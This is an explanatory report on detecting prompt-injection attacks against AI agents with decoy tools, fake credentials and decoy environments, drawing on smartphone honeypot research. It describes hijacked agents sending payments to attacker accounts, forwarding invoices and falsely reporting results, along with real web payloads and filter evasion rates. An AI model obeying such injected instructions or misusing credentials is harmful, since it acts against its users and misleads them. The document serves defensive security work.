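# Detecting novel attacks on deployed AI agents through decoy environments

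## What decoys are and why they can catch unknown attacks

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, a shell or a web browser. To do useful work, it needs accounts and permissions, and it has to read text that strangers wrote. An attacker can plant instructions in that text, and the agent sometimes follows them with its user's authority. The planted instructions are called a prompt injection, which is indirect when it arrives in data the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email.

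Decoys are one way to detect that an injection has worked. A defender places something that no legitimate task needs, such as a fake tool or a fake password, in the agent's environment and raises an alert when the agent touches it. Defenders used decoys on servers, and later on smartphones, before applying them to agents. The method suits agents because the alert depends on what the agent does, not on how the attacker phrased the instruction. It can therefore catch a novel attack, one for which the defender has no signature, rule or training example.

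### From a poisoned email to a bank transfer

An agent is a model that a program, called the harness, runs in a loop. The harness sends the model the user's task and a list of tools with a description of each. The model answers with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the values to pass to it. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then makes another call or gives a final answer, and the loop continues until the task is finished.

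In an invented example, a user asks an office agent to pay the invoices that came in this week. The model calls the email tool, and the harness returns four messages. Three are invoices, and the fourth contains a note, in white type on a white background, that a supplier's account number has changed and that an overdue balance of 4,800 euros must go to the new account first. The harness adds all four messages to the prompt in the same way. The model treats the note as part of its task and produces a call to the payment tool with the attacker's account number. The harness executes the call because it is well formed, the tool is on the agent's list and the bank credentials are valid. The agent then reports to the user that all invoices are paid.

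The attack was tool misuse by a hijacked agent. The agent was acting on an attacker's instructions, and it used its legitimate tools for a purpose its user did not authorise. Nobody stole a password and no malicious program ran. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the same sequence for web pages. The attacker plants text on a page, a user sends an agent there for an ordinary task, and the agent follows the attacker's instructions against whatever servers or databases it can reach.

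The weakness lies in how language models process text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can stop it with parameterised queries, which pass commands and data to the database separately. A language model doesn't separate the two, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

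David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. He advises using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and logging enough, including tool calls, to detect misuse. Attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls may reveal its early stages. Google's security team takes a similar position. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

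### Attacks outside the laboratory

Two reports from April 2026 show that people do plant such instructions on public websites. Google searched for popular injection phrases in Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each hold 2 to 3 billion web pages. Its researchers used the company's Gemini model to assess whether each match was out of place on its page, then checked the remaining matches by hand. Malicious matches rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The injections were generally unsophisticated. Many were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or notices telling AI systems to stay away, and the few that tried to steal data were crude. The search started from known phrases, so it could not find injections with unfamiliar wording.

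The security company Forcepoint examined live sites, and Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes what it found. One page contained complete payment instructions in a hidden comment: a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and the buttons to press. Another used its metadata to steer agents towards a donation link on the payment service Stripe. Sewani treats all ten payloads as evidence of active weaponisation, which seems too strong for the whole set, since one is an instruction to write a poem about corn and another to mention cows repeatedly. He reports no completed theft. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered both investigations, noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani did suspect shared tooling, because the same templates appeared on several sites.

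Other companies have found attacks with the same aims. Unit 42 found injections that attempt unauthorised transactions, and one on a scam advertisement that tried to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which that trick had worked on a deployed reviewer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text that pushes agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

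The software that agents install can also contain injections. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers a study by the vendor Ox Security of 542,207 open-source components. These included agent skills, which are installable packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent, and servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, in which the hostile text is in the tool itself. This percentage is not a rate for MCP servers in general.

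Attempts to attack AI agents are real and probably growing, but there is little public evidence of successful theft. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often a typical business agent is attacked, so any detector has to work without one.

### Why filters miss new attacks

A common defence is a filter, a classifier that scores each incoming email, page or tool result and blocks whatever scores above a threshold. Developers train filters on known attacks and harmless text. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three publicly released filters. He set each filter's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard test set and kept it fixed while changing the attacks. One group of attacks consisted of 150 documents with an added instruction that overrode the model's task but contained nothing harmful, such as an order to reply in another language. The filters missed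 69%, 69% and 97% of these and scored the missed attacks as almost certainly safe.

Biswas attributes the failure to the filters responding more to harmful subject matter than to the presence of a command inside a document. One filter gave a set of harmless-sounding instructions an average attack score of 0.52 when they were presented alone and 0.07 when they were placed inside ordinary documents. Novelty explains only part of the result, because at the same thresholds the filters also missed between 53% and 84% of the attacks in the standard test set.

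*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides a cleaner test of novelty. Fomin, who works at the agent-security company Zenity, trained classifiers on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, then repeated the training with one whole dataset left out each time. On one dataset, accuracy was 94.5% when the classifier had trained on other samples from that dataset and 69.1% when it had trained on none, though the two figures come from somewhat different pools of samples. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, which suggests that a filter can score well by learning what each dataset looks like. The test didn't include attackers who adapt to the filter, so it doesn't measure how much lower accuracy could fall against them.

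Fomin also tested available filters. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections and raised false alarms on 0.4% of harmless text. A filter from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless text. Guard models that screen for dangerous requests, a related but different task, show a similar drop on new material. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the model that did best on public test prompts fell from 91.0% accuracy on those prompts to 33.8% on 145 prompts the researchers wrote for the study.

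Training on more examples of known attacks does not necessarily protect an agent better against new ones. Developers often harden the agent's own model by running an automated attack tool against it and retraining it on every injection that worked. *PIPETTE* (2026) questions the assumption that a tool which finds more successful attacks will produce a more resistant model. In the experiment, described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), one attack tool collected 7,132 working injections against a small model and another collected 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods not used in the training. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy with the larger training set on 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy on 11. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers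 had picked tasks they knew to be weak, but the copy with the larger training set did worse in three of four set-ups.

The researchers attribute this to attack tools rewording the same trick once they find one that works. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that a defence has to withstand every technique because an attacker needs only one that works. It cites a case in which training on attacks clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. More varied training reduces the problem. According to Help Net Security, when the PIPETTE team trained models on deliberately varied techniques, less than half a percent of off-the-shelf attacks succeeded against them on a public test bed, but attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks.

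### Why contact with a decoy is evidence

*Optional Traps* (2026) essentially defines a honeypot as a system with no production purpose, set up so that any contact with it is suspect. A honeytoken is the data equivalent, a fake credential or record whose use, or appearance somewhere else, raises an alert. One early form mixed false passwords into a password file, so that a thief who cracked the file and logged in with one of them revealed the theft.

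An agent can also be given a decoy tool, a fake entry in its tool list that no legitimate task needs. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector with five decoy tools, whose names suggest functions such as an administrator's shell or a dump of system keys. A decoy environment imitates the agent's whole surroundings (files, accounts, tools, services), records every action, and puts no real assets at risk.

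Decoys also differ in how much they let a visitor do. A low-interaction decoy only imitates responses. For example, a fake login page might reject every password and record each attempt. Such a page is cheap and fairly safe to run, but it shows little beyond an attacker's first move. A high-interaction decoy runs the real software, so the defender can watch an attack unfold over many steps. It costs more, and the defender has to make sure nobody can use it to reach real systems.

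A filter compares text with earlier attacks, whereas a decoy records an event, such as a call to a tool or a login with a certain key. That event is the same whether the injection is in English or Turkish, in plain text or hidden in an image. Suppose the email in the invented case had told the agent to search the company's files for more bank logins, and the defender had left a fake one there. The first attempt to use the fake login would raise an alert, even if the email's wording matched no earlier attack.

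A decoy would have missed the email as first described, though, because the email led straight to the real payment tool with real credentials. A decoy also isn't triggered when the agent reads an injection and ignores it, so detection rates depend heavily on whether they are measured against successful attacks or all attempts. AgentShield, a system of fake tools and credentials inside a working agent, caught 90.7% to 100% of the successful attacks on commercial models but only 25.8% to 36.5% of all attempts, according to *AgentShield* (2026).

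Contact with a decoy does not prove an attack. *Beyond Pattern Matching* claims "one hundred percent precision" for its decoy tools because no harmless request leads to them. That is the design's aim, and the paper leaves benchmarking the tools for later work. A model may call a fake tool because the tool's name sounds useful for the task, or try a fake password it found while debugging. A good decoy should have a very low false alarm rate, but somebody has to measure it for each agent.

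### Rare attacks and false alarms

How low it has to be follows from the rarity of attacks. Let *p* be the share of runs that contain an attack, *r* the share of those attacks that raise an alert, and *f* the share of harmless runs that raise one. The share of alerts that are correct is then

*r* × *p* / (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

The table applies this to one million agent runs, 100 of which contain an attack (1 in 10,000). All its rates are invented.

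| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 95 of 100 | 1% | 9,999 | about 0.9% |
| Decoy | 50 of 100 | 0.001% | about 10 | about 83% |
| Decoy that the agent sometimes touches by mistake | 50 of 100 | 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 5% |

The filter catches nearly twice as many attacks as the decoy, but a security team would have to read more than a hundred of its alerts to find one attack. With the good decoy, five alerts in six are real. In the last row, one stray call in a thousand harmless runs makes most of the decoy's alerts false. A filter that kept its 95% detection rate could match the good decoy's share of real alerts if its false alarm rate fell to about 0.002%, but none of the filters above comes near that combination. Prompt Guard 2's alerts would also be mostly false if attacks were this rare,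 with about 0.9% of them real at the rates Fomin measured.

In practice, filters probably perform worse against decoys than the table shows, because a filter judges every document and a single run may involve dozens. If an agent reads 20 documents and the filter has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others, about 18% of harmless runs will produce an alert. However, the decoy in the table misses 50 attacks. A filter that blocks text automatically can still be useful when a wrong block does little harm, and a defender can run both. Decoys are particularly useful for producing alerts that are few and reliable enough for a person to investigate each one.

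Google and Sewani both found that, on the open web, the phrases that mark an injection are also common in security researchers' articles about injections. Most of the results from a simple search of the archive were harmless.

### Three uses of decoys

The main subject here is using decoys to catch attacks on one's own agent. The agent works for the defender, the attacker can reach it only through text or tools, and the decoy shows when the agent has started acting for the attacker.

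Decoys can also catch intruders who use agents to break into systems. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) dates this line of work to late 2024, when Reworr and Volkov put prompt injections into a honeypot to make attacking agents reveal themselves, and Pasquini and colleagues used injections to make such agents sabotage their own attack. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), decoys lure the attacking agent into an isolated copy of the service. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* describes a test by Tracebit, a company that sells decoy credentials, of agents built on five leading models in an imitation of a corporate cloud account. Over 152 runs with and without a decoy, the agents completed at least one attack path in 91% of the runs without it and in 15% of those where the decoy contained text meant to trigger their safety training. The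 decoys raised alerts in all cases, though this was the vendor's own test. Such work is relevant to protecting agents when the intruder targets agent infrastructure, such as an exposed MCP server or the service that runs a company's model.

Researchers also use decoys to test whether a model misbehaves when no attacker has told it to do anything. They give it a tempting opportunity, such as a password it has no business using, and watch what it does. Testing the model's own dispositions requires different experiments from detecting attacks, but the resulting behaviour can look the same in a log. When an agent in daily use calls a decoy tool, the defender cannot tell from the call alone whether an injection, a mistake or the model's own inclination caused it, and has to review everything the agent had read before the call.

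## From smartphone honeypots to agent decoys

Researchers faced a similar problem with smartphones in the early 2010s. A phone held its owner's contacts, messages and bank logins, and an app the owner had installed in good faith could use them for somebody else. Several groups designed honeypots to observe such attacks. Their designs contain the main parts of a decoy environment for agents: a realistic device, a separate layer that watches it, and a way to limit the damage. But the designs also relied on signs of an attack that a hijacked agent doesn't give.

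### Honeypots on and around the phone

*Smartphone Honeypots* (Mulliner, 2011) describes four problems. The builder has to choose between real phones, emulators and complete simulation, and has to record exactly what the attacker does. A compromised phone must not be used to attack others or to run up charges through premium-rate calls and texts. Attackers must also be able to find the honeypot. They can find a honeypot server by scanning its address, but a phone is less visible, so Mulliner suggested publishing its number, email address and messaging accounts as widely as possible. The honeypot would then open the links it received to get infected.

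HoneyDroid, a design that Mulliner, Liebergeld and Lange presented in the same year, ran Android on real phone hardware. A microkernel, a very small operating system, ran underneath Android and kept it isolated. Erturk (2015) explains in *Two Trends in Mobile Security* that this isolation is needed because a honeypot cannot reliably detect and record malware if its core parts are vulnerable. He was less sure that attackers would come, because smartphones rarely run network services that a stranger could notice. He also thought that having a honeypot search for malicious sites somewhat conflicts with the idea of a honeypot. Other researchers treated such "client honeypots", which imitate a vulnerable user, as an established type.

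Wählisch, Vorbach and colleagues (2013), in *Design, Implementation, and Operation of a Mobile Honeypot*, measured how many attacks from the internet reach a device on a mobile network. Their honeypots were ordinary Linux PCs that connected to the mobile network through USB sticks and showed intruders a file system modelled on a phone's. Two standard scanning tools could not distinguish Android from Linux, so the researchers saw no need for handsets. Most of the software was low-interaction. One part offered a remote login with a trivial password and kept a copy of whatever an intruder downloaded, but did not let new programs run. For comparison, the team ran the same software on a university network, a home DSL line and a darknet (a range of internet addresses that offers no services).

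In November 2012 the mobile connection received 15,591 requests, or about 22 an hour. The home line received about 57 an hour, the darknet about 85, and the university network more than 22 million over the month. These hourly rates are based on the paper's monthly counts, but its text gives the mobile and home rates for the wrong networks. The researchers counted every incoming connection as an attack, so the figures mostly measure background scanning.

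The intruders who logged in behaved much as they would on any Linux server. They tried the usual Linux folders, even where these did not exist, and ignored Android's own processes. One looked for the address book and stored photos, but such attacks were very rare, and the honeypots captured no malware written for Android or iOS. Wählisch and colleagues concluded that malicious apps were a greater threat to phones than unsolicited connections. Their honeypots had no user who might install such an app, so they could measure only the threat from unsolicited connections.

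NEMESYS, a research project funded by the European Union, planned a smartphone honeypot that would include the user. *Security for Smart Mobile Networks* (Gelenbe, Gorbil and colleagues, 2013) describes a phone split into two virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share the same hardware. The honeypot machine runs an almost unmodified Android and has no direct access to the phone's communication hardware, so all its traffic passes through the infrastructure machine, which taps it, logs events and looks for suspicious behaviour. Because the infrastructure machine controls the connection, it can stop malware from attacking other devices or subscribing the user to paid services. It also takes snapshots of the honeypot's file system, which investigators can examine after an attack and use to restore the phone to a clean state.

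The project's initial research had found that most mobile malware spread through social engineering, in which criminals trick users into installing it. Gelenbe and colleagues therefore planned to give their modified phones, which they called nomadic honeypots, to volunteers who would use them as their main phones, visit malicious sites and install dubious apps. This solved the visibility problem, because even a phone that runs no network services can encounter malware through the sites its owner visits and the apps they install. A second tool, the honeyclient, would visit sites and install apps automatically, using an Android emulator with artificial input. The paper describes plans and reports no captured attacks.

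In *Participatory Honeypots*, Stirparo and Beslay (2013) saw two risks in nomadic honeypots. If malware broke the separation between the virtual machines, the operator would lose control of an infected phone. Few people might volunteer once they knew that a third party was monitoring their calls, texts and internet traffic. Stirparo and Beslay proposed letting people use their own phones to try out an app on a remote system. They wanted real people because some malware stays dormant when it recognises random touches on the screen.

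Malware may also notice the virtualisation. Erturk names this as the drawback of HoneyDroid's approach, and adds that malware may run differently in the honeypot. Di Pietro and Lombardi (2018), in *Virtualization Technologies and Cloud Security*, write that nobody can fully hide a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, and that code inside a virtual machine can quite easily detect that it is in one. This weakness probably matters less for agents, because companies routinely run them in containers or virtual machines on shared cloud hardware, so an attacker who finds signs of virtualisation has learned little. Implausible files and accounts are more likely to reveal an agent decoy.

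### An attack without new code or new permissions

An agent fills the roles of both the nomadic phone and its volunteer, because it holds the accounts and also acts on the messages. A defender therefore doesn't need a person to fall for the trick. Several other differences affect what a decoy must contain and what its sensors must record.

Measurements of running agents help explain some of them. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded processor use, memory and tool calls while the coding agent Claude Code worked through 144 software tasks, using GLM-4.7-Flash for 111 runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 33. The study covers one agent program and one collection of tasks, and it was about sharing hardware efficiently, not security. The claims below about hijacked agents are inferred from these measurements and from how agents work.

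Handset malware is a program that an analyst can take apart. Erturk analysed the Android adware Plankton and found the list of commands that its operators could send to an infected phone. Once analysts have examined a sample, scanners can recognise the same program elsewhere. In 2013, this was already not enough to catch new malware, and Gelenbe and colleagues wanted to monitor behaviour as well. A prompt injection is a piece of text, and different wording may have the same effect. An analyst can usually tell from the text what the attacker wanted, but not whether a particular model will follow the instructions. An agent decoy therefore has to preserve everything the agent read, and the defender has to run the agent to find out what the text does.

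On a phone, the malicious app is also a separate program. Android runs each app in its own sandbox, so it is easier to trace a text message or file access to the app responsible. A hijacked agent contains no separate malicious program. New processes are a poor warning sign too, because the harness that Zheng and colleagues describe starts one for each tool call. Tool names are also of little help. With GLM, 98.8% of tool time went to Bash, a command shell that can run almost anything, and the peak memory of Bash calls differed by a factor of 13.7 depending on the command.

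Sensors for an agent therefore need to record the full content of each call and the task the user set. Zheng and colleagues built a wrapper that places every shell command in its own control group, a Linux mechanism for measuring and limiting the resources used by a set of processes. They use it to allocate memory, but a monitor could use the same boundary to link a network connection to the call that opened it. This would be less useful for a mail tool that works through a remote service, because the important events happen on someone else's server.

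Permissions were another useful sign on phones. Android showed users what access an app wanted when they installed it, and a long list of unneeded permissions was suspicious. Erturk found that apps containing TigerBot, a Trojan that attackers controlled by text message, obtained an unusual variety of intrusive permissions. An instruction injected into an agent needs no additional permission, because the agent already has its user's authority.

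Decoys can replace the missing signal, since a fake credential is in effect a permission that the agent's task doesn't require. On a phone, the malicious app created the mismatch between permissions and task by requesting more than it needed, but in an agent's environment the defender has to create it in advance by planting decoys.

### Runs that differ from one another

Zheng and colleagues gave the agent the same task three times, and it produced three entirely different solutions, taking 402, 222 and 259 seconds. The agent may vary just as much in how it responds to an injection, obeying it in one run and ignoring it in the next, although the study did not test this. If so, a single run in which nothing happens is weak evidence that a document is harmless.

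The number of runs a defender needs depends on how often the injection works. Suppose that it succeeds with probability *q* in each run, independently of the others. The chance of seeing at least one success in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 0.2, a single run misses the attack four times out of five, and the defender needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. If *q* is 0.05, the defender needs 59 runs. An injection that rarely works can still be worth sending to thousands of agents, so defenders cannot ignore low values of *q*.

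Phone malware, like an injection, didn't always reveal itself in one run. According to Erturk, Google's Bouncer, which screened apps for the Android Market, checked each one for only five minutes, and an app could behave normally until the check was over. But the malicious code was usually in the package, where an analyst who suspected the app could look for it. For an injection, the corresponding check is to run the agent again.

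Repeated runs take time and memory. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the median task took about eight minutes, so 14 runs in sequence would take nearly two hours and 59 runs about eight hours. Starting the container and the agent accounted for 31% to 48% of the total time, largely because the container images were big, averaging 3.5 gigabytes. A defender can run several decoys in parallel, but memory limits how many. If each agent is allocated its peak of 2 to 4 gigabytes, a machine with 128 gigabytes can run 32 to 64 of them. Phone researchers had to choose between emulators, which reset in seconds, and real phones, which took much longer to restore but were harder to recognise as decoys. Agent decoys also incur model fees. Resetting the container may not be enough either, because it doesn't undo changes on the mail server, such as emails the agent has sent or deleted.

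This affects what a snapshot has to contain. Much of the evidence on an infected phone is in its file system, as new apps, changed settings or altered files. An agent also has a context, the text of its task so far, which it uses to choose its next step. Zheng and colleagues warn that killing an agent destroys minutes of accumulated context and that a restart may lead to a different solution. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes for later sessions. An injected instruction saved in those notes could take effect days after the email that carried it. An agent decoy should therefore save the context and memory along with the files, preferably before and after each tool call.

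The warning about killing agents also applies to responding to an alert. Zheng and colleagues recommend slowing or freezing an agent that uses too much memory instead of terminating it. With a decoy, freezing also lets the defender examine the agent at the moment it did something suspicious.

Unusual speed is also harder to interpret. Forty text messages in a minute would look odd on a phone that a person operates by hand, but an agent often works in bursts. With Haiku, 98.5% of the large jumps in memory use happened during tool calls, which took up 28.5% of the sampled time. The pattern was weaker with GLM, where tool calls contained 67.3% of the jumps and took up 35.8% of the time. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent also executed the same test command at least three times in succession, and in one case 56 times. A rule that raises an alert after several identical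 actions would produce false alarms in most of these harmless runs. Sensors should record every call as it happens, because simple operations such as reading or editing a file took less than half a second on average, and a sensor that checks the system once a second could miss one completely.

### The same theft on a phone and in a mailbox

An invented example shows how much of a phone's monitoring would work for an agent. A user installs a free game from an unofficial app store. The game asks for access to contacts and text messages, copies the address book to a server abroad, and sends 20 texts to a premium number. Each text costs $5, a price Erturk reports for a similar fraud against Russian users, so the user loses $100.

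In the second case, an agent sorts the incoming mail of a small company. One email, supposedly from an auditor, contains an instruction to forward all of last quarter's invoices to an outside address. The agent searches the mailbox, finds 20 invoices and forwards them with its own mail tool. It then goes back to sorting mail.

The table applies the handset sensors to both thefts. The results are inferences from the designs, and nobody has run this comparison. The table assumes that a monitor watches the agent's machine as NEMESYS planned to watch a phone, and that the monitor cannot read the encrypted traffic to the mail provider.

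| Handset sensor | Malicious game | Hijacked mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Signature scan | Alert if the game is known malware | No alert, because the attacker installs nothing |
| Permission check | Alert, because a game hardly needs to send texts | No alert, because the user already allowed the agent to send mail |
| Watch for unfamiliar programs | Alert when the new app reads the address book | No alert, because the usual agent uses its usual tool |
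| Communication tap | Alert on the texts or the upload to an unknown server | No alert, but a record of traffic to the usual mail provider |
| Premium-service block and billing records | Alert, and the block prevents the charges | No alert, because the emails cost nothing |
| File-system snapshots | Evidence of the new app | Little evidence, because the forwarded emails are on the mail server |

None of these sensors raises an alert for the second theft. The communication tap comes closest. If it could read each tool call before encryption, it would capture the outside address, and a rule against sending invoices to unknown recipients could raise an alert. But that rule would also raise an alert whenever a real auditor or a new accountant asked for invoices.

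The defender could put a fake invoice in the mailbox, containing a fake login for a supplier's payment site. Access to the invoice alone would prove little, because a legitimate request for all invoices would include it. But an honest auditor has no reason to try the login, so its use would be much stronger evidence of theft. The alert would come only if the thief tried the login, and only after the invoices had left the company.

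### What carries over

Agents need isolation as much as phones did, but the usual way of running agents provides less of it. Zheng and colleagues ran each task in a container, which shares its host's operating system. According to Di Pietro and Lombardi, containers separate applications much less strongly than virtual machines do. A decoy should therefore run in a virtual machine if a hijacked agent may run hostile programs in it. The decoy also needs an equivalent of the block on premium texts. For a mail agent, this could be a mail server that accepts outgoing messages and reports them as sent but keeps them inside the decoy.

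The outside monitor also works for agent decoys, provided it can observe tool calls as well as machine activity. Di Pietro and Lombardi require that an intruder be unable to notice, disable or alter such a monitor. They also point to a conflict between secrecy and quick reaction, since a monitor that stops an attack may reveal its presence. Their solutions include disguising the reaction as routine maintenance, for example by restarting the machine from a fresh image, and taking a snapshot to react later. Reacting later risks letting the attacker do more in the meantime, but this risk is lower in a decoy environment than in a working system.

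Snapshots are still useful if they include the agent's context and memory, and so is realistic use, which Bouncer lacked. Erturk reports that Bouncer tested every app with the same phone account, which had exactly one contact and two photos. An agent decoy with an almost empty mailbox would be similarly unconvincing. Under the NEMESYS plan, volunteers would provide realistic use but give up some privacy. A defender can instead give a decoy agent ordinary office tasks, so that no volunteer has to be monitored. Filling the mailbox with employees' real emails would still compromise privacy.

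Code signatures, permission checks and one conclusive test run do little against an attack that consists only of text, but they still help somewhat when the attack arrives as software. For example, a scanner can compare the scripts in an agent skill with known malware, and a document-formatting skill that asks for access to the mailbox is suspicious. The defender still has to run an agent with the skill several times to find out what the skill's written instructions make it do.

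## Decoy tools and credentials inside a working agent

A defender can put decoy tools and credentials in an agent that does real work. Every tool call passes through the harness, so the harness can detect contact with a decoy without inspecting the machine underneath. The agent keeps serving its user, and nobody has to build a simulated workplace for it. But the decoys sit beside real accounts, where a missed attack does real damage and a false alarm interrupts somebody's work.

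### How the traps work

A decoy tool appears in the list of tools that the harness sends the model, but it has no real function. If the model calls it, the harness recognises the name and raises an alert. The harness can then stop the run, or return a made-up result to see what the agent does next. The sample configuration in *Securing AI Agents with Honeypots*, from the open-source honeypot project Beelzebub, defines two decoy tools for an MCP server, one for managing user accounts and one for reading system logs. Both report success and return an invented user's email address and last login.

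A fake credential needs a place where the agent can read it and a sensor that detects it later. The sensor can search every outgoing call from within the harness, or it can sit at the service the credential seems to belong to and report any attempt to log in with it. A sensor at the service still works after the credential has left the company and an attacker tries it from another machine.

The remaining trap checks calls to the agent's real tools. The harness compares the recipient, account number or web address in each call with an allowlist of approved values and raises an alert if the value isn't on it. The allowlist isn't a decoy, because it contains nothing fake, but it produced most of the AgentShield system's alerts on one model.

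An allowlist of suppliers' accounts could have caught the invented invoice attack, which decoys would have missed. The attacker's account number would not have been on the list, so the harness would have raised an alert before the money left. But it would also have raised a false alarm whenever a supplier changed banks.

### From honeypot functions to decoy tools

In *Preventing prompt injections with Honeypot functions*, Neuse described an early version of this defense soon after OpenAI let developers attach functions, the forerunners of today's agent tools, to a prompt. He runs WunderGraph, a company that makes software for connecting APIs. In his example, a customer sends the name of a country, and an agent looks up the capital and returns its weather. A malicious customer could send an instruction to load a certain web address, and the agent might obey because it has a function for loading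 pages. WunderGraph's software first passes the input to a second agent that serves as a trap. The name of a country gives this agent no reason to call a function, so the software rejects the input if the agent tries to call one.

This method tests a piece of text before the real agent sees it, so it is closer to a filter than to a decoy in a working agent. It suits input that should be plain data, but would not suit an assistant whose users legitimately ask it to do things. It also doesn't cover the pages and emails an agent fetches later. Because an agent's behavior varies between runs, an attack that the trapped agent ignores may still work on the real one. Neuse checked for false alarms with a single harmless input, "Germany".

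The security company CyberArk put decoys into the agent's own tool list. Niv Rabin, its principal software architect, described these "honeypot actions" on the company's engineering blog in 2025, and InfoQ's *How CyberArk Protects AI Agents with Instruction Detectors and History-Aware Validation* (2026) explains how they fit into a larger pipeline. The decoys do nothing when called. Their descriptions match suspicious requests, such as questions about the system's internals or attempts to extract its prompt. When the model chooses a tool for such a request, a decoy should fit better than any real tool.

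Rabin considers responses from outside APIs and databases the real source of vulnerability. For those, his team relies on a second model that reads all incoming data and blocks anything that resembles an instruction. One of his examples shows why decoy tools would not be enough. An agent retrieves three pieces of data, each harmless on its own, which together tell it to stop processing and report that it could not find a safe. An agent that obeys gives a false answer but makes no unusual call, so it never touches a decoy tool. Because the instruction appears only when the pieces are combined, the second model rereads all earlier responses along with each new one. InfoQ gives no detection or false alarm rates for the pipeline.

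In July 2026 the open-source project prompt-shield added the five decoy tools that *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes. Its detector raises an alert when the agent calls a decoy or when a decoy's name appears in the input text. The second check could catch an injection before the agent acts on it, but because it is a text filter, any document that mentions the tools by name, including prompt-shield's own documentation, would also set it off. The project's 20 unit tests check that the code handles both cases and the different formats in which agent frameworks write tool calls, but they don't measure how often a hijacked agent calls a decoy.

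### Fake credentials where the agent can read them

A coding agent on a developer's machine can usually read whatever the developer can, including cloud keys, remote-login keys and command history. *Honeypots for AI Agents* proposes planting fake credentials among them and compares two tools for this. Canarytokens can generate a fake key for Amazon's cloud service, backed by a real user account, and monitors the service's activity log for any use of the key. The log delays the alert by some minutes. Snare plants 18 types of credential in the usual locations, including keys for OpenAI and Anthropic and settings for MCP servers. Its Amazon trap raises the alert on the developer's own machine when a program looks up the key, before any request goes out.

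The article treats any access to a planted credential as a signal, which is probably too broad for agents, as it was for the fake invoice. The article itself lists as a risk that well-behaved agents may read credential files while gathering context. Even an attempt to use the key can be innocent on a shared machine, where a colleague may find it and try it for real work. The article also notes that traps cover only the places where someone has put them. A project that keeps its credentials in an unusual folder needs its own traps.

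Decoys can also go into the agent's settings. *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* suggests adding a fake server to the agent's MCP configuration. An intruder who already controls the developer's machine may read that file for further targets, and connecting to the fake server reveals the intruder. Many agents connect to every configured server at startup to fetch tool lists, so the defender has to disable the decoy's entry for the agent or ignore these first connections. Companies have begun to sell similar traps. SecurityBrief UK reports that Acalvio places fake credentials and decoy tools in files and configurations that agents are likely to search. Acalvio's chief executive promises to detect attackers quickly, before they reach real assets, but the report of the launch contains no test results to support this.

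A decoy's location can matter more than the number of decoys. In *Optional Traps*, an attacking agent had to steal records from a mock service. In the first experiment, the service leaked a real key, and the decoys, a backup file and an old internal API, were placed alongside the leak. The agent read the real key, exported the records in six requests and never touched a decoy, but each of the two set-ups was run only once. The researcher then replaced the real key with a fake one. Another agent, which knew from its instructions where to look, used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions and got no records in any of them. Removing the leak without planting anything also prevented theft in all 20 sessions, so the fake key added detection but no further protection.

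These agents ran on small models and attacked from outside, whereas a hijacked agent already has its user's access. The result should still apply in that an agent directed straight to a real credential will skip any fakes nearby, so a defender should move the real credential and leave a fake in its place.

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, derive the chance of detection when real and fake credentials are in the same context. Suppose there are *m* real credentials and *k* fake ones, the attacker obtains one of them at random, and the detector misses a leaked fake with probability *β*. The chance of detection is

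*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*).

With two real credentials, six fakes and a detector that misses nothing, the chance of detecting the theft of one credential is 75%. The formula holds only if the attacker can't tell which credentials are real. If a note in the same context identifies the password for the customer database, an attacker can use an injection to request that password, and the six fakes may not help. In the design that Chauhan and Revankar tested, the program that runs the tools holds the real credentials, and the model's context contains only fakes. This makes *m*, the number of real credentials in the context, zero, so any credential that leaks from the context is a fake.

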